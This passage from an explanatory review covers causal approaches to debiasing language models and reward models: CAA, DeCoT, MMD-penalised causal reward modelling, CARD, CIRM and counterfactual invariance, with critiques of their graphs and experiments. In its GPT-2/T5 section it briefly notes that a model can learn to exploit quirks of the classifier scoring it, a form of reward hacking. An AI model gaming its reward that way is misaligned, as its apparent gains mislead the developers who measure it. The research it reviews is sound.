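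The intervention is the fine-tuning itself, which Xia and colleagues write as do(L = L_θ), where θ stands for the new parameters. They say it cuts the backdoor paths. They do not estimate P(Y | do(L = L_θ)), arguing that traditional instrumental estimates often assume linear relations, while language models are far from linear. Instead, they compare the outputs of the original and fine-tuned models for the same prompt. They take a change in the output as a sign of a causal effect. If the output doesn't change, they attribute it mainly to the confounders.

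### The weight and the training objective

CAA is a modification of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm for reinforcement learning. PPO works as follows:

1. The model in training writes an output for a prompt, and the reward model gives it a score, r.
2. The algorithm subtracts a penalty, called the KL penalty, if the model's probabilities have moved away from those of the original model. A coefficient β sets the size of the penalty.
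3. A second network predicts how well the output will do. The advantage, Aₜ, measures how much better or worse things went after token t than this network expected.
4. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

The objective that training maximises is

J(θ) = E[ min( vₜAₜ, clip(vₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Aₜ ) ]

Here vₜ is the token's probability in the model being trained, divided by its probability in the original model. The experiments use ε = 0.2, so raising this ratio above 1.2 for a good token or lowering it below 0.8 for a bad one brings no further gain.

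CAA also has the original model write an output for the same prompt, which the reward model scores as r_init. The difference between the scores becomes a weight:

w = |r_init − r|

The algorithm then rescales the weights so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1:

ŵ = (w − w_min) / (w_max − w_min)

For example, weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 become 0, 0.5 and 1. The final objective is ŵ · J(θ), so the prompts on which the two models' scores differ most have the most influence on training.

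The weight ignores the direction of the change. If fine-tuning raises the score for a prompt from 0.2 to 0.9, the weight is |0.2 − 0.9| = 0.7, the same as if it lowers the score from 0.9 to 0.2. The direction still affects training through the advantage, which will usually be positive for an output that scores 0.9 and negative for one that scores 0.2. PPO would therefore encourage the first output and discourage the second, with the weight determining only how strongly it does so.

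The weight is less helpful when both models write something toxic. If both outputs score 0.1, the weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt, even though the output is bad and the advantage may be strongly negative. Xia and colleagues describe the weighting as a way to penalise small changes in reward, but multiplying by a small number only makes the example count for less. By their reasoning, confounders dominate an output that doesn't change, so CAA trains least on the cases that Xia and colleagues would consider most biased.

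Chance also affects the weight, because a language model can write different outputs for the same prompt. Suppose the original model's outputs for a prompt score 0.2 half the time and 0.9 the other half. Two samples from this model will get different scores half the time, so the average weight is 0.35 before any fine-tuning. A single pair of scores is therefore not enough to separate the effect of fine-tuning from this variation.

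### Experiments with GPT-2 and T5

Xia and colleagues tested CAA on four datasets. The goal for GPT-2 was to write positive continuations of film reviews from IMDB and less toxic continuations of prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The goal for T5, a model that turns one text into another, was to summarise news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum without slanted wording. From RealToxicityPrompts, they used 16,000 prompts for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing.

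The reward models were three existing classifiers trained on human labels for tweet sentiment, toxic speech and news bias. A model can learn to exploit the quirks of the classifier that scores it, so Xia and colleagues also scored the outputs with two other classifiers per task that they had not used in training. Each cell in the table gives the training classifier's score followed by the two held-out classifiers' scores, all averaged over three runs.

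| Test | Original model | PPO | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, positive sentiment (higher is better) | 0.552 / 0.437 / 0.413 | 0.839 / 0.760 / 0.690 | 0.891 / 0.793 / 0.730 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity (lower is better) | 0.117 / 0.205 / 0.089 | 0.083 / 0.175 / 0.078 | 0.049 / 0.145 / 0.057 |
| CNN/DailyMail, slant (lower is better) | 0.444 / 0.357 / 0.282 | 0.366 / 0.306 / 0.227 | 0.326 / 0.287 / 0.222 |
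| XSum, slant (lower is better) | 0.313 / 0.214 / 0.158 | 0.260 / 0.178 / 0.153 | 0.190 / 0.161 / 0.148 |

CAA did better than PPO in all twelve comparisons. The toxicity result is the most convincing. As measured by the training classifier, PPO reduced toxicity from 0.117 to 0.083, and CAA reduced it to 0.049, twice the reduction. CAA's reduction was also twice PPO's when measured by one held-out classifier, and almost three times PPO's when measured by the other.

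The results for slant depend much more on which classifier measures it. On XSum, CAA beat PPO by 0.070 when measured by the classifier used to train it, but by only 0.017 and 0.005 when measured by the held-out classifiers. On CNN/DailyMail, the corresponding figures were 0.040, 0.019 and 0.005. Much of CAA's extra improvement may therefore come from a better fit to the training classifier. Xia and colleagues don't report how much the three runs varied, so we can't tell whether a difference of 0.005 is more than noise.

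Text quality hardly declined. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model and is usually lower for fluent text. On RealToxicityPrompts, it was 31.34 with PPO and 30.91 with CAA. On XSum, one measure of overlap with reference summaries rose slightly, from 0.212 to 0.216, while a measure of similarity in meaning fell from 0.476 to 0.469.

In the public peer reviews (ACL ARR, 2024), one reviewer suspected that training had stopped too early. Xia and colleagues replied with results from a longer run on the validation prompts. Between 500 and 1,100 training steps, PPO's toxicity fell from 0.113 to 0.110, while CAA's stayed at 0.074. PPO was therefore not close to catching up, at least with these settings.

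### Removing the KL penalty

The KL penalty keeps the model close to the original, while CAA gives extra weight to outputs whose scores differ from the original model's. Another reviewer asked whether the two conflict. Xia and colleagues replied that they work on different dimensions, because the penalty compares token probabilities regardless of any goal, while the weight compares scores for a particular goal. They also ran both algorithms on RealToxicityPrompts without the penalty.

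| KL penalty | Toxicity with PPO | Toxicity with CAA | Perplexity with PPO | Perplexity with CAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On (β = 0.3) | 0.083 | 0.049 | 31.34 | 30.91 |
| Off (β = 0) | 0.034 | 0.025 | 88.92 | 90.23 |

Without the penalty, both models became much less toxic and much less fluent. CAA's lead over PPO shrank from 0.034 to 0.009.

PPO without the penalty was less toxic than CAA with it. Lowering β can therefore reduce toxicity without any weights, though it also makes the text somewhat less fluent. An intermediate value such as β = 0.1 might have brought PPO close to CAA's toxicity with little loss of fluency, but Xia and colleagues tested only the two extremes. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of CAA's advantage a better choice of β would remove.

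They also didn't compare CAA with other ways of weighting the examples. One useful control would have been to shuffle the weights among the prompts, to test whether CAA's results depend on the differences in reward. Another would have been to give extra weight to any output with an unusually low score, which requires neither the original model nor a causal graph.

### What the classifiers measured

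None of the four tests measures social bias, because none compares the model's treatment of different groups. A negative film review doesn't show bias against any group. The toxicity score is an average over all prompts, so it can fall even if the gap between groups stays the same or grows. The slant classifiers detect loaded wording in news and similar texts, but a summary could use neutral words throughout and still mention a woman's appearance and a man's qualifications.

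Xia and colleagues mention social, gender and political biases as reasons for studying news summaries. They also argue that a reward model can handle more general biases than the word lists in Causal-Debias. This is plausible in principle, since a developer could use a reward model that scores differences between groups. But testing the idea would require pairs of prompts that differ only in the group they mention, and the experiments include none. When a reviewer asked for a comparison with other debiasing methods, Xia and colleagues discussed Causal-Debias rather than running an experiment.

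### Whether the reward model acts as an instrument

The ratio estimate divides one change by another, and CAA doesn't do this. An instrument also has to vary, as the coin flip does from user to user, but each experiment has only one reward model. One could compare training with no training, but it would still be unclear what to divide by, because the cause in the graph is an entire language model with millions of parameters. A change in the model can't be expressed as a single number, as a change of 0.4 in the share of friendly replies can.

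The notation also blurs the difference between the reward model R and the score r. The weight is made of scores, and the reward model computes each score from an output, so the arrow runs from Y to r. Because the weight depends on the outcome, it can't be an instrument for the cause of that outcome.

Whether the exclusion condition holds depends on how the outcome is measured. After training, the reward model no longer influences what the language model writes. But if the reward model also scores the toxicity of that text, R directly affects the measured outcome. Scores from the held-out classifiers avoid this problem, which is another reason to prefer them.

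More fundamentally, there is no hidden confounder for an instrument to correct for, just as there was none in Causal Prompting, because developers set the model's parameters themselves. Even if the graph is right, both of its backdoor paths run through the prompt, which is observed. Comparing the two models on the same prompt blocks both paths, and CAA already does this when it computes the weight.

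In this graph, the learned link between certainty and insults is part of the model's own effect, along the path U → L → Y, and not confounding. The same is true of the shortcuts in Causal Prompting. An intervention that set L to the original parameters would cut the arrow from U to L, but the model would insult people just as often. Fine-tuning helps because it changes those parameters. Ordinary PPO also changes them, with the same reward model and the same arrow from R to L, so the graph does not explain why CAA does better.

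Xia and colleagues offer the weights as evidence that CAA detects biased associations. One prompt includes the claim that theatres "are certainly playing a role in fattening up their audience". GPT-2 continued it with an attack on a group of people in the video game industry, and the weight was 2.95 before rescaling. Xia and colleagues attribute the attack to a possible link between the confident phrase and talk of conspiracy theories in the training data. Two prompts with harmless continuations had weights of 0.06 and 0.05. But the weight is high whenever the two models' outputs get very different scores, whatever the reason. A more direct test would be to replace "certainly" with "perhaps", or "99 percent sure" with "fairly sure", and count how often GPT-2 still produces an insult.

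A real instrument in this setting would need random assignment. For reinforcement learning from human feedback, Fokoué proposes randomly assigning templates that fix the format of a response but not its content, to estimate how quality affects people's ratings without the influence of surface features such as length and bullet points. Fokoué did not test the idea. If a template changes only the format, it doesn't change quality, so the relevance condition fails. Any effect on the ratings must then come through format, which is the influence the instrument was supposed to exclude.

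### What the reviewers objected to

The ACL ARR area chair described the method as "an easy tweak to PPO" but called the causal perspective novel and recommended publication after minor revisions. One reviewer concluded that CAA amounted to scaling the PPO loss for each sample, and argued that other training objectives, such as DPO, do something similar implicitly. Xia and colleagues agreed that CAA can be seen as per-sample scaling, but replied that the causal graph and the new interpretation of the reward model were themselves contributions.

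That defence makes the accuracy of the graph more important, and the same reviewer doubted the arrow from the prompt (X) to the model (L). Xia and colleagues answered that different examples in a prompt lead to different behaviour, and that research has likened this to a form of training. But in their notation, do(L = L_θ) sets the model's parameters, which a prompt doesn't change. A prompt changes the activations and the output, and the arrow from X to Y already covers that effect. Without the arrow from X to L, the path L ← X → Y disappears, and the prompt is a confounder only through its supposed link with the training data.

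The reviewer found the paper promising but kept a score of 2.5, where 3 means "good", because the causal interpretation needed more work. Two other reviewers were satisfied with the replies about longer training and the KL penalty. One of them had suggested dropping the do-notation from the method and simply saying that training changes the parameters, which would not require any change to the algorithm.

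### External knowledge as an instrument

In *DeCoT*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose using facts supplied in the prompt as the instrument instead. They target a model's tendency to rely on what it learned in training when it should use those facts. They do not target social bias. In their graph, the model's internal knowledge is a hidden confounder, the chain of thought is the cause and the answer is the outcome. They combine the instrument with front-door adjustment.

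DeCoT has the model write several chains of thought. For each chain, it replaces a name or other entity in the supplied facts with a false one, leaves the chain unchanged and measures how much the model's confidence in its answer falls. A large fall suggests that the chain makes good use of the facts, so DeCoT gives that chain more weight.

Facts in a prompt have a clear advantage over a reward model as an instrument because researchers can change them at random for each question. The problem is the exclusion condition, which requires the facts to affect the answer only through the chain of thought. DeCoT changes the facts while holding the chain constant, so any change in the answer must bypass the chain. The quantity DeCoT uses as a weight would therefore be zero if the facts were a valid instrument. It may still be useful for identifying which chains depend on evidence.

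A reviewer of DeCoT objected, much as the reviewer of CAA did, that the graph has an arrow from the model's internal knowledge to the question, although the user writes the question. Wu and colleagues replied that models learn from text written by people, so the model's knowledge and the question are bound to be related, and that many earlier papers draw a similar arrow. The reviewer raised the score slightly but did not accept the explanation. A shared origin would make the two correlate without making one influence the other.

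Compared with an ordinary chain of thought, DeCoT raised the share of exactly correct answers by 7.67 points for GPT-3.5, 6.47 for Llama 2 and 5.95 for Flan-T5. The standard errors on the individual datasets were between 1.15 and 2.29 points. The four datasets test knowledge and reasoning, and none compares social groups. *Unbiased Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks in Large Language Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later applied conditional front-door adjustment to the same kind of task.

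### Reward models that share the bias

The independence condition matters even to developers who don't use instrumental variables. Xia and colleagues concede that their reward models may not fully meet it, since an ideal one would inherit no biases from its training data or the prompts. They also warn that reinforcement learning can strengthen the biases of a poor reward model. In reply to a reviewer who called the condition counterintuitive, they gave the example of a reward model trained mostly on non-toxic text, which might be bad at recognising toxicity. That example concerns accuracy, but a reward model could be accurate on average and still share a bias with the language model.

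Such shared biases are likely, because developers usually build a reward model from a pretrained language model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open reward models, some based on Llama and some on Gemma. They had the models score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models gave relatively high ranks to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and the Gemma models to words about relationships, such as "love". The difference appeared even between reward models trained on identical preference data, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the pretrained models.

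These experiments covered general values, not social groups, and did not include the classifiers in CAA. But the experiments are evidence that pretraining text influences the reward model, and Xia and colleagues' graph has no arrow for that influence. The pretraining texts of different models overlap heavily, so the same text may influence both the reward model and the language model it is supposed to correct.

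Human judgements can also introduce confounding. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out that the people who rate a model's answers have often written the prompts too. Medical experts, for example, tend to ask specialised questions and like the jargon-filled answers they get. Their expertise is then a confounder, and a reward model trained on their ratings may learn to favour jargon for everyone.

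Direct tests have also found group bias in reward models. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models on matching texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models' accuracy in predicting human preferences was about 4% lower for the African American Language texts, and they often gave those texts lower scores.

CAA could amplify a bias like this. Suppose a reward model scores a harmless reply 0.4 in African American Language and 0.9 in mainstream English. If fine-tuning moves the language model from the dialect version to the mainstream one, the weight is 0.5, the same as for removing an insult that had lowered the score by 0.5. Training would then teach the model to avoid the dialect, and the reward model would score the change as an improvement. Held-out classifiers would reveal the mistake only if they did not share the bias.

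## Training reward models that ignore group membership

Developers usually train a reward model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. For each pair, a rater has marked the better answer. The Bradley–Terry model, the standard choice, turns the two scores into a probability:

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Here x is the prompt, r is the reward model's score, and σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training raises the probability the model assigns to the raters' choices. The score can therefore depend on anything that helps predict those choices, including a mention of someone's gender or race.

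### How a reward model learns to score by group

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, put short statements such as "I am a woman" in front of answers and measured how the scores changed. One of their reward models, based on Llama 2 7B, was trained on comments from a legal advice forum, with upvotes as the ratings. Given two copies of the same answer, it scored the copy with "I am a woman" higher than the unmarked copy in 98.8% of cases, and higher than the copy with "I am a man" in 90.5%. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse answer in each pair cut the model's accuracy in picking the better answer from 79% to 61%.

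The direction of the bias depended on the preference data. Reward models trained on forum comments tended to favour "I am black" over "I am white", while those trained on machine-written answers tended to favour "I am white". The underlying language models had different leanings before this training and similar ones afterwards. Kumar and colleagues conclude that most of the bias came from the preference data. Christian and colleagues found that pretrained values can survive training on identical preference data, which suggests that this is not always so.

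In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) changed the group mentioned in the prompt rather than in the answer, because few real answers begin with "I am a woman". Skywork-Reward-V2, a current reward model, scored identical answers 0.243 points higher on average when the prompt mentioned a white person instead of a Black person, and 0.236 points higher when it mentioned a man instead of a woman.

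That average shift does no harm in group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that only compares answers to the same prompt. But the shift was 0.379 for answers written for the male version of the prompt and 0.088 for answers written for the female version. In effect, each answer got a bonus of about 0.15 under its own version. For race, the bonus was about 0.09. Reinforcement learning with this bonus can train a model to answer men and women differently.

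### Who the raters are and what they want

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat the prompt and the two answers as the treatment and the rater's choice as the outcome. Learning what causes people to prefer an answer then requires versions of the three conditions for backdoor adjustment:

- Consistency: the recorded choice is the one this rater would make when shown this prompt and these answers.
- Unconfoundedness: nothing unrecorded about the raters influences both the texts they see and the choices they make.
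- Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No dataset could contain every possible text, so they relax positivity to cover combinations of underlying features, such as topic, tone and correctness. This weaker condition can still fail, for example when nearly all the formal answers in a dataset are in mainstream English, which leaves a reward model little evidence for separating formality from dialect.

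Unconfoundedness fails easily when raters write their own prompts, as in the earlier example of medical experts who like jargon. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied a similar problem with HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. Some of its raters judged helpfulness and wrote ordinary requests, while others judged harmlessness and wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The researchers varied how often the rater's aim matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, three different reward models were less than 55% accurate on mismatched cases, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatches.

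It also helped to train a second network to predict the rater's aim from the reward model's internal representation, and to adjust the representation so that this prediction failed. But this requires a record of each rater's aim, which developers rarely have. Assigning prompts to raters at random would prevent this confounding. The experiment concerned raters' aims rather than their social groups.

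### Counterfactual invariance

A developer can try to remove a group bias by editing the preference data. Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each comparison, added random identity statements to the answers and kept the original label. This greatly reduced the effect of the statements on accuracy. Like word swaps, this method requires a list of edits and assumes that the edits never change which answer is better.

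Causal reward modelling, which Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, does not require edited copies. Its goal is counterfactual invariance, a requirement that Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) had defined for text classifiers in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. Let T be a prompt and answer together, and Z the group they mention. T(z) is the text as it would have been if the group had been z and nothing else had changed. A reward model r is counterfactually invariant to Z if

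r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all groups z and z′

Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this equation directly. But under certain assumptions it has a consequence that ordinary data can test. With two groups, 0 and 1, the argument is:

1. The scores of texts about group 0 have the distribution of r(T(0)) among those texts.
2. If Z is unrelated to the parts of the text it does not influence, these texts are no different from the others in those parts. An invariant score depends only on those parts, so r(T(0)) has the same distribution among all texts.
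3. By invariance, r(T(0)) equals r(T(1)), so the scores of texts about group 1 have this distribution too.

An invariant reward model's scores are statistically independent of the group, written r(T) ⊥ Z. The scores therefore have the same distribution for every group, not just the same average.

The second step depends on the causal graph. Wang and colleagues' graph includes an arrow from Z to the rater's choice, so raters can be biased, but it has no link between Z and the part of the text that Z does not influence. In real conversations, topic often provides such a link. For example, texts that mention elderly people are more likely to be about pensions than texts that mention teenagers. If the answers about pensions are better, an invariant reward model should give them higher scores, but enforcing independence would penalise it for doing so.

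Veitch and colleagues show that the right independence condition for the scores depends on how the data arose. If the text influences the label and a hidden common cause links the group to the label, the scores should be independent of the group, which fairness researchers call demographic parity. If the label influences the text, the scores should be independent of the group within each value of the label, which they call equalised odds. Equalised odds is also the right condition, under a further assumption, if selection links the group to the label. Wang and colleagues tried both an unconditional version, which compares all answers, and a conditional version, which compares preferred and rejected answers separately, but their graph supports only the unconditional one.

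Passing either test does not establish invariance. Suppose half the texts about each gender are formal, and a reward model gives high scores to formal texts about men and informal texts about women. Both genders then have the same distribution of scores, yet changing the gender in any text would change its score. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that no set of independence conditions limits how often this happens. They also prove that if the group influences every input, then in almost all models with discrete variables the only invariant functions are constant. An invariant reward model would then give every answer the same score, which would make it useless.

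### The maximum mean discrepancy penalty

To enforce independence, Wang and colleagues penalise differences between the groups' score distributions. Their measure is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which finds the function, within a chosen family, whose average differs most between two distributions. In practice, one can compute its square from a similarity function k, which is 1 for identical scores and approaches 0 for distant ones:

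MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 · E[k(a, b)]

Here a and a′ are scores from one group, and b and b′ are scores from the other. The first two terms measure similarity within each group and the last measures similarity between them. With a suitable k, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. The full loss is

L = −E[log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))] + λ · Σ MMD²(P_m, P_m′)

where y_w is the preferred answer, y_l is the rejected one, P_m is the distribution of scores in group m, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The sum runs over pairs of groups.

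In an invented example, a reward model gives two answers about men scores of 3 and 1, and two answers about women scores of 2 and 0. In each pair, the rater preferred the answer with the higher score. The difference is 2 in both pairs, so the preference loss is −log σ(2) = 0.127. Using k(a, b) = exp(−(a − b)²), the average similarity is 0.509 within each group and 0.276 between them:

MMD² = 0.509 + 0.509 − 2 × 0.276 = 0.466

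With λ = 1, and counting the pair of groups once, the total loss is 0.593. Lowering both of the men's scores by 1 would reduce the penalty to zero without changing the preference loss, so the total would fall to 0.127.

However, if the prompts name the group, this shift does no harm in GRPO. The penalty can miss a more harmful bonus for answers tailored to a group. If answers written for men gain 0.15 under men's prompts and answers written for women gain 0.15 under women's prompts, both distributions move up equally and the MMD stays at zero.

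### The discrimination experiment

Wang and colleagues tested the method on social bias as well as on length, flattery and misleading keywords. For social bias, they selected the HH-RLHF texts that contained words from a list of demographic terms. This gave 35,567 samples, of which they used 90% for training. They divided the texts into 60 groups by combining four age categories, three genders and five races.

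The categories are rough. The third gender category includes "gay" and "lesbian", which refer to sexual orientation, and the white category includes "middle eastern". Words such as "old" and "black" often don't describe people. Wang and colleagues don't explain how they categorize a text that mentions a woman but not her age or race.

They used each reward model to train a language model with PPO, then tested it on Discrim-Eval, the 70 yes-or-no decisions that Li and colleagues had used to test prompts. The explicit version states a person's age, gender and race. The implicit version states the age but suggests gender and race only through a name. The table shows how strongly each characteristic affected the decisions, and lower numbers mean less discrimination. The first row shows the language model before reinforcement learning.

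| Reward model | Explicit: gender | Explicit: race | Explicit: age | Implicit: gender | Implicit: race | Implicit: age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.015 | 0.227 | 0.251 | 0.523 |
| Ordinary | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.007 | 0.181 | 0.230 | 0.261 |
| Causal, conditional | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.264 | 0.181 | 0.060 |
| Causal, unconditional | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.018 | 0.070 | 0.213 | 0.036 |

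The unconditional model roughly halved the average bias score on the implicit test, from 0.224 with the ordinary reward model to 0.107. Most of the improvement was for age, which is stated outright even in the implicit test. Gender bias also fell considerably, but racial bias barely fell. The conditional model made gender bias worse on the implicit test. On the explicit test, both causal models did better than the ordinary one on gender and race and worse on age, though all these scores were small. Wang and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how reliable the smaller differences are.

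To check whether the penalty made the models less useful, they had GPT-4o compare answers to 1,000 ordinary HH-RLHF prompts from the models trained with the penalty and the model trained on the ordinary reward. They report that the penalty had minimal effect, but show the win rates only in a chart. In another test, models classified film reviews that mentioned music, acting or comedy. The conditional version of the penalty lowered average accuracy from 73.9% with the ordinary reward model to 57.6%, while the unconditional version raised it to 88.0%.

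### Recovering the unbiased factors

A penalty discourages a reward model from using group information but does not guarantee that it stops. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARD, a method for separating out the unwanted information before it reaches the reward model. CARD assumes that hidden factors generate each text, and that some of them depend on an unwanted attribute while the others are independent of it. The reward model receives only the independent factors.

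The first of their two theorems proves that, when S is known, one can recover the factors independent of S, up to a reversible transformation, if S affects the other factors strongly enough. This means that any pattern in the hidden factors that involves the S-dependent ones must have a different probability under at least two values of S. The theorem doesn't identify each independent factor separately, but the reward model only needs their combined information.

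CARD approximates this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each text into a few numbers and learns to reconstruct the text from them. Training divides the numbers into two sets and penalises dependence between S and the set meant to be unbiased. A small network then learns the raters' preferences from that set alone. If S is a social group, the penalty also removes any legitimate quality that correlates with the group, as in the pension example.

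Ng and colleagues mention discrimination as a motivation but tested only flattery and misleading keywords. In the flattery test, they made the phrase "Yes, you are right" a sign of a good answer in training and then weakened the connection. CARD's worst-case accuracy was 63%, compared with 54% for causal reward modelling and 47% for an ordinary reward model. In the keyword test, which used shoe reviews, the figures were 60%, 34% and 31%.

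Separating the factors may explain only part of the gain. In the keyword test, a reward model that used all the autoencoder's numbers, including the biased ones, reached 55% in the worst case, compared with 31% for the ordinary model. Most of the improvement therefore came with the compressed representation itself. Separation mattered more for bias, since using only the unbiased numbers cut the average bias score from 0.42 to 0.15.

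### Overwriting neurons in the reward model

Both methods above require training. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead overwrite neurons in a finished reward model, much as Vig and colleagues did in GPT-2. Their method, CIRM, has three steps:

1. Run the reward model on 500 examples and record each neuron's activation at the last token.
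2. Find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly with an unwanted feature.
3. Set these neurons to their median values whenever the model scores an answer.

If m* stands for the medians, the comparison between two texts becomes r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*), where each x is a prompt with an answer. This difference is a controlled direct effect, with the selected neurons as the mediator. Any influence the feature has through other neurons remains.

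The five features were length, number of paragraphs, word overlap with the question, exclamation marks and bold text, none of which concerns a social group. CIRM had a small effect on the reward models. For FsfairX, a reward model based on Llama 3, accuracy on pairs where the better answer was shorter rose from 77.93% to 78.02%, while a simple penalty on length raised it to 85.12%. But unlike CIRM, the length penalty lowered accuracy on pairs where the better answer was longer.

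The results were better when a smaller reward model, GRM, chose the training data for Llama 3. Intervening on only 1.7% of GRM's neurons raised Llama 3's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.47% to 50.13%.

Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would work for other biases. For social groups, the median could cause a problem. If most of the 500 examples were about men, the median could be typical of men, and the model would score texts about women partly as if they were about men.

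### When the group label is missing

Causal reward modelling needs a group label for every training text, but keyword searches leave many texts unlabelled. For example, Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on texts in African American Language. Such texts need not name a race, so a keyword search could miss the dialect.

Ng and colleagues' second theorem covers cases where the unwanted attribute is unknown, using differences between raters. If one rater cares about accuracy, clarity and length, and another about accuracy, clarity and politeness, the factors they share are accuracy and clarity. The shared factors can be recovered if each rater's score is a weighted sum of the factors and the raters vary enough. They are the unbiased factors only if every rater uses all the legitimate factors and no unwanted factor influences every rater. The second requirement is a serious obstacle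 to removing social bias, because if all the raters mark down a dialect, the method will count the dialect as a legitimate reason for a lower score. Ng and colleagues did not test this version on text.

Another option is to have a language model infer the group from the prompt, which Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) propose in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*. Random errors in the inferred labels would hide part of the gap between the groups' average scores. Suppose two equally large groups have average scores of 1 and 0, and 20% of the labels in each group are wrong. The labelled groups then have averages of 0.8 and 0.2, so the measured gap is 0.6 instead of 1. Systematic errors are worse, because if the model recognises women only when they write in a stereotypical way, training will protect only those women.

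Choi and colleagues limit how much a measure of fairness may differ between groups. Their basic measure is the average probability that the reward model assigns to the raters' choices. Mire and colleagues found that reward models are less accurate on African American Language and give it lower scores. The limit could correct the lower accuracy, but it might not correct the lower scores, because a reward model can predict raters' choices equally well for every group even when those choices are prejudiced.

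### When the group matters to a good answer

Invariance is the wrong goal when the correct answer depends on the group, as it can for a question about health risks. Choi and colleagues allow for some of these cases by distinguishing sensitive attributes from unrestricted ones, which play a role similar to resolving variables. In their example, an educational chatbot may adapt its advice to a student's age but not to their gender. However, a single rule for each attribute is not enough, because gender can be essential to some questions and irrelevant to others.

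Demir and colleagues label each pair of prompts instead. Their dataset has 2,582 pairs that differ only in gender or race:

- 1,737 are invariant, such as a request for cooking instructions, and both versions should get equivalent answers.
- 379 are dependent, such as a request for notable female or male filmmakers, and the answer has to change.
- 466 are agnostic, such as a request for advice before a blind date, and either approach is acceptable.

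Their most successful method works on the invariant pairs. It takes the answers written for the male version of a prompt, swaps the gendered words, and scores them under the female version, along with the answers originally written for the female version. Training penalises a difference between the two average scores, then repeats the comparison with the male and female versions reversed. Because both sets of answers are scored under the same prompt, this comparison can detect the tailoring bonus that an MMD penalty can miss.

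They tested the new method on Qwen3-4B, after fine-tuning on texts that did not mention people. Ordinary GRPO made the model more helpful but also increased the differences between groups. With the new method, the model kept most of the gain in helpfulness, and the differences still grew, but more slowly. When training included all three kinds of pair and the penalty applied only to the invariant ones, the quality of answers to dependent prompts held steady, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it.

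GPT-5.6 Sol assigned the labels, following a policy that Demir and colleagues developed with experts. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are contestable. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the scoring rules, to avoid presenting their own view of when group membership matters as the correct one.

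## Generating text with selected causal effects removed

Demir and colleagues decided in advance which prompts a group characteristic may affect. Okanović and colleagues let the user choose, for each request, which routes from the characteristic to the output are acceptable. Their method, Causally Fair Generation (CFG), removes the effects along the other routes. It can write profiles of invented job applicants, for example, so that an agency can test its software without exposing anyone's real data.

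The mediators in CFG's causal graph are facts about people, such as education, whereas those in Vig and colleagues' experiments are parts of a network.

### The standard fairness model

Drawing a full causal graph means deciding about an arrow between every two variables. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, offer a template that requires less, the standard fairness model. The analyst only sorts the variables into four groups:

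- X is the protected attribute, such as sex.
- Z contains background variables that X does not influence, such as age.
- W contains mediators that X may influence, such as education.
- Y is the outcome, such as salary.

X and Z may each influence W, and all three may influence Y. X and Z may also share hidden common causes. The template allows no other hidden common causes between the groups. For example, no unrecorded factor can affect both education and salary.

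A language model can write several of these facts in one text. Okanović and colleagues therefore replace W and Y with an ordered list of outputs, each of which may influence all the later ones. In their main example, the user supplies an applicant's sex and age, and the model writes the education, employment and salary. Education is both an output and a mediator between sex and salary. They assume the outputs share no hidden common causes either.

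### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Under this model, a gap between two groups consists of a direct effect, an indirect effect (here through education, employment or both) and a spurious effect. The spurious effect comes from differences in background, here in age, and is not caused by sex.

Suppose men earn $60,000 on average and women $50,000. The decomposition gets from one figure to the other in three steps:

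| Whose salary | Average | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Men as they are | $60,000 | |
| The same men, paid as women would be with the men's education and employment | $56,000 | −$4,000 (direct) |
| The same men, also with the education and employment they would have had as women | $51,000 | −$5,000 (indirect) |
| Women as they are | $50,000 | −$1,000 (spurious) |

The two middle rows describe people who don't exist, but the standard fairness model makes it possible to compute their salaries from ordinary data. With x₀ for men and x₁ for women, the second row is

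Σ over z and w of E(Y | x₁, z, w) · P(w | x₀, z) · P(z | x₀)

The analyst takes women's average pay for each combination of age, education and employment, and weights it by how common that combination is among men.

The published formula has minus signs that can confuse, because it measures the indirect and spurious effects in the opposite direction from the direct effect:

DE = 56,000 − 60,000 = −4,000

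IE = 56,000 − 51,000 = 5,000

SE = 51,000 − 50,000 = 1,000

women's average − men's average = DE − IE − SE = −10,000

When Okanović and colleagues report results, they reverse the signs of the last two effects so that the three parts simply add up.

### Business necessity

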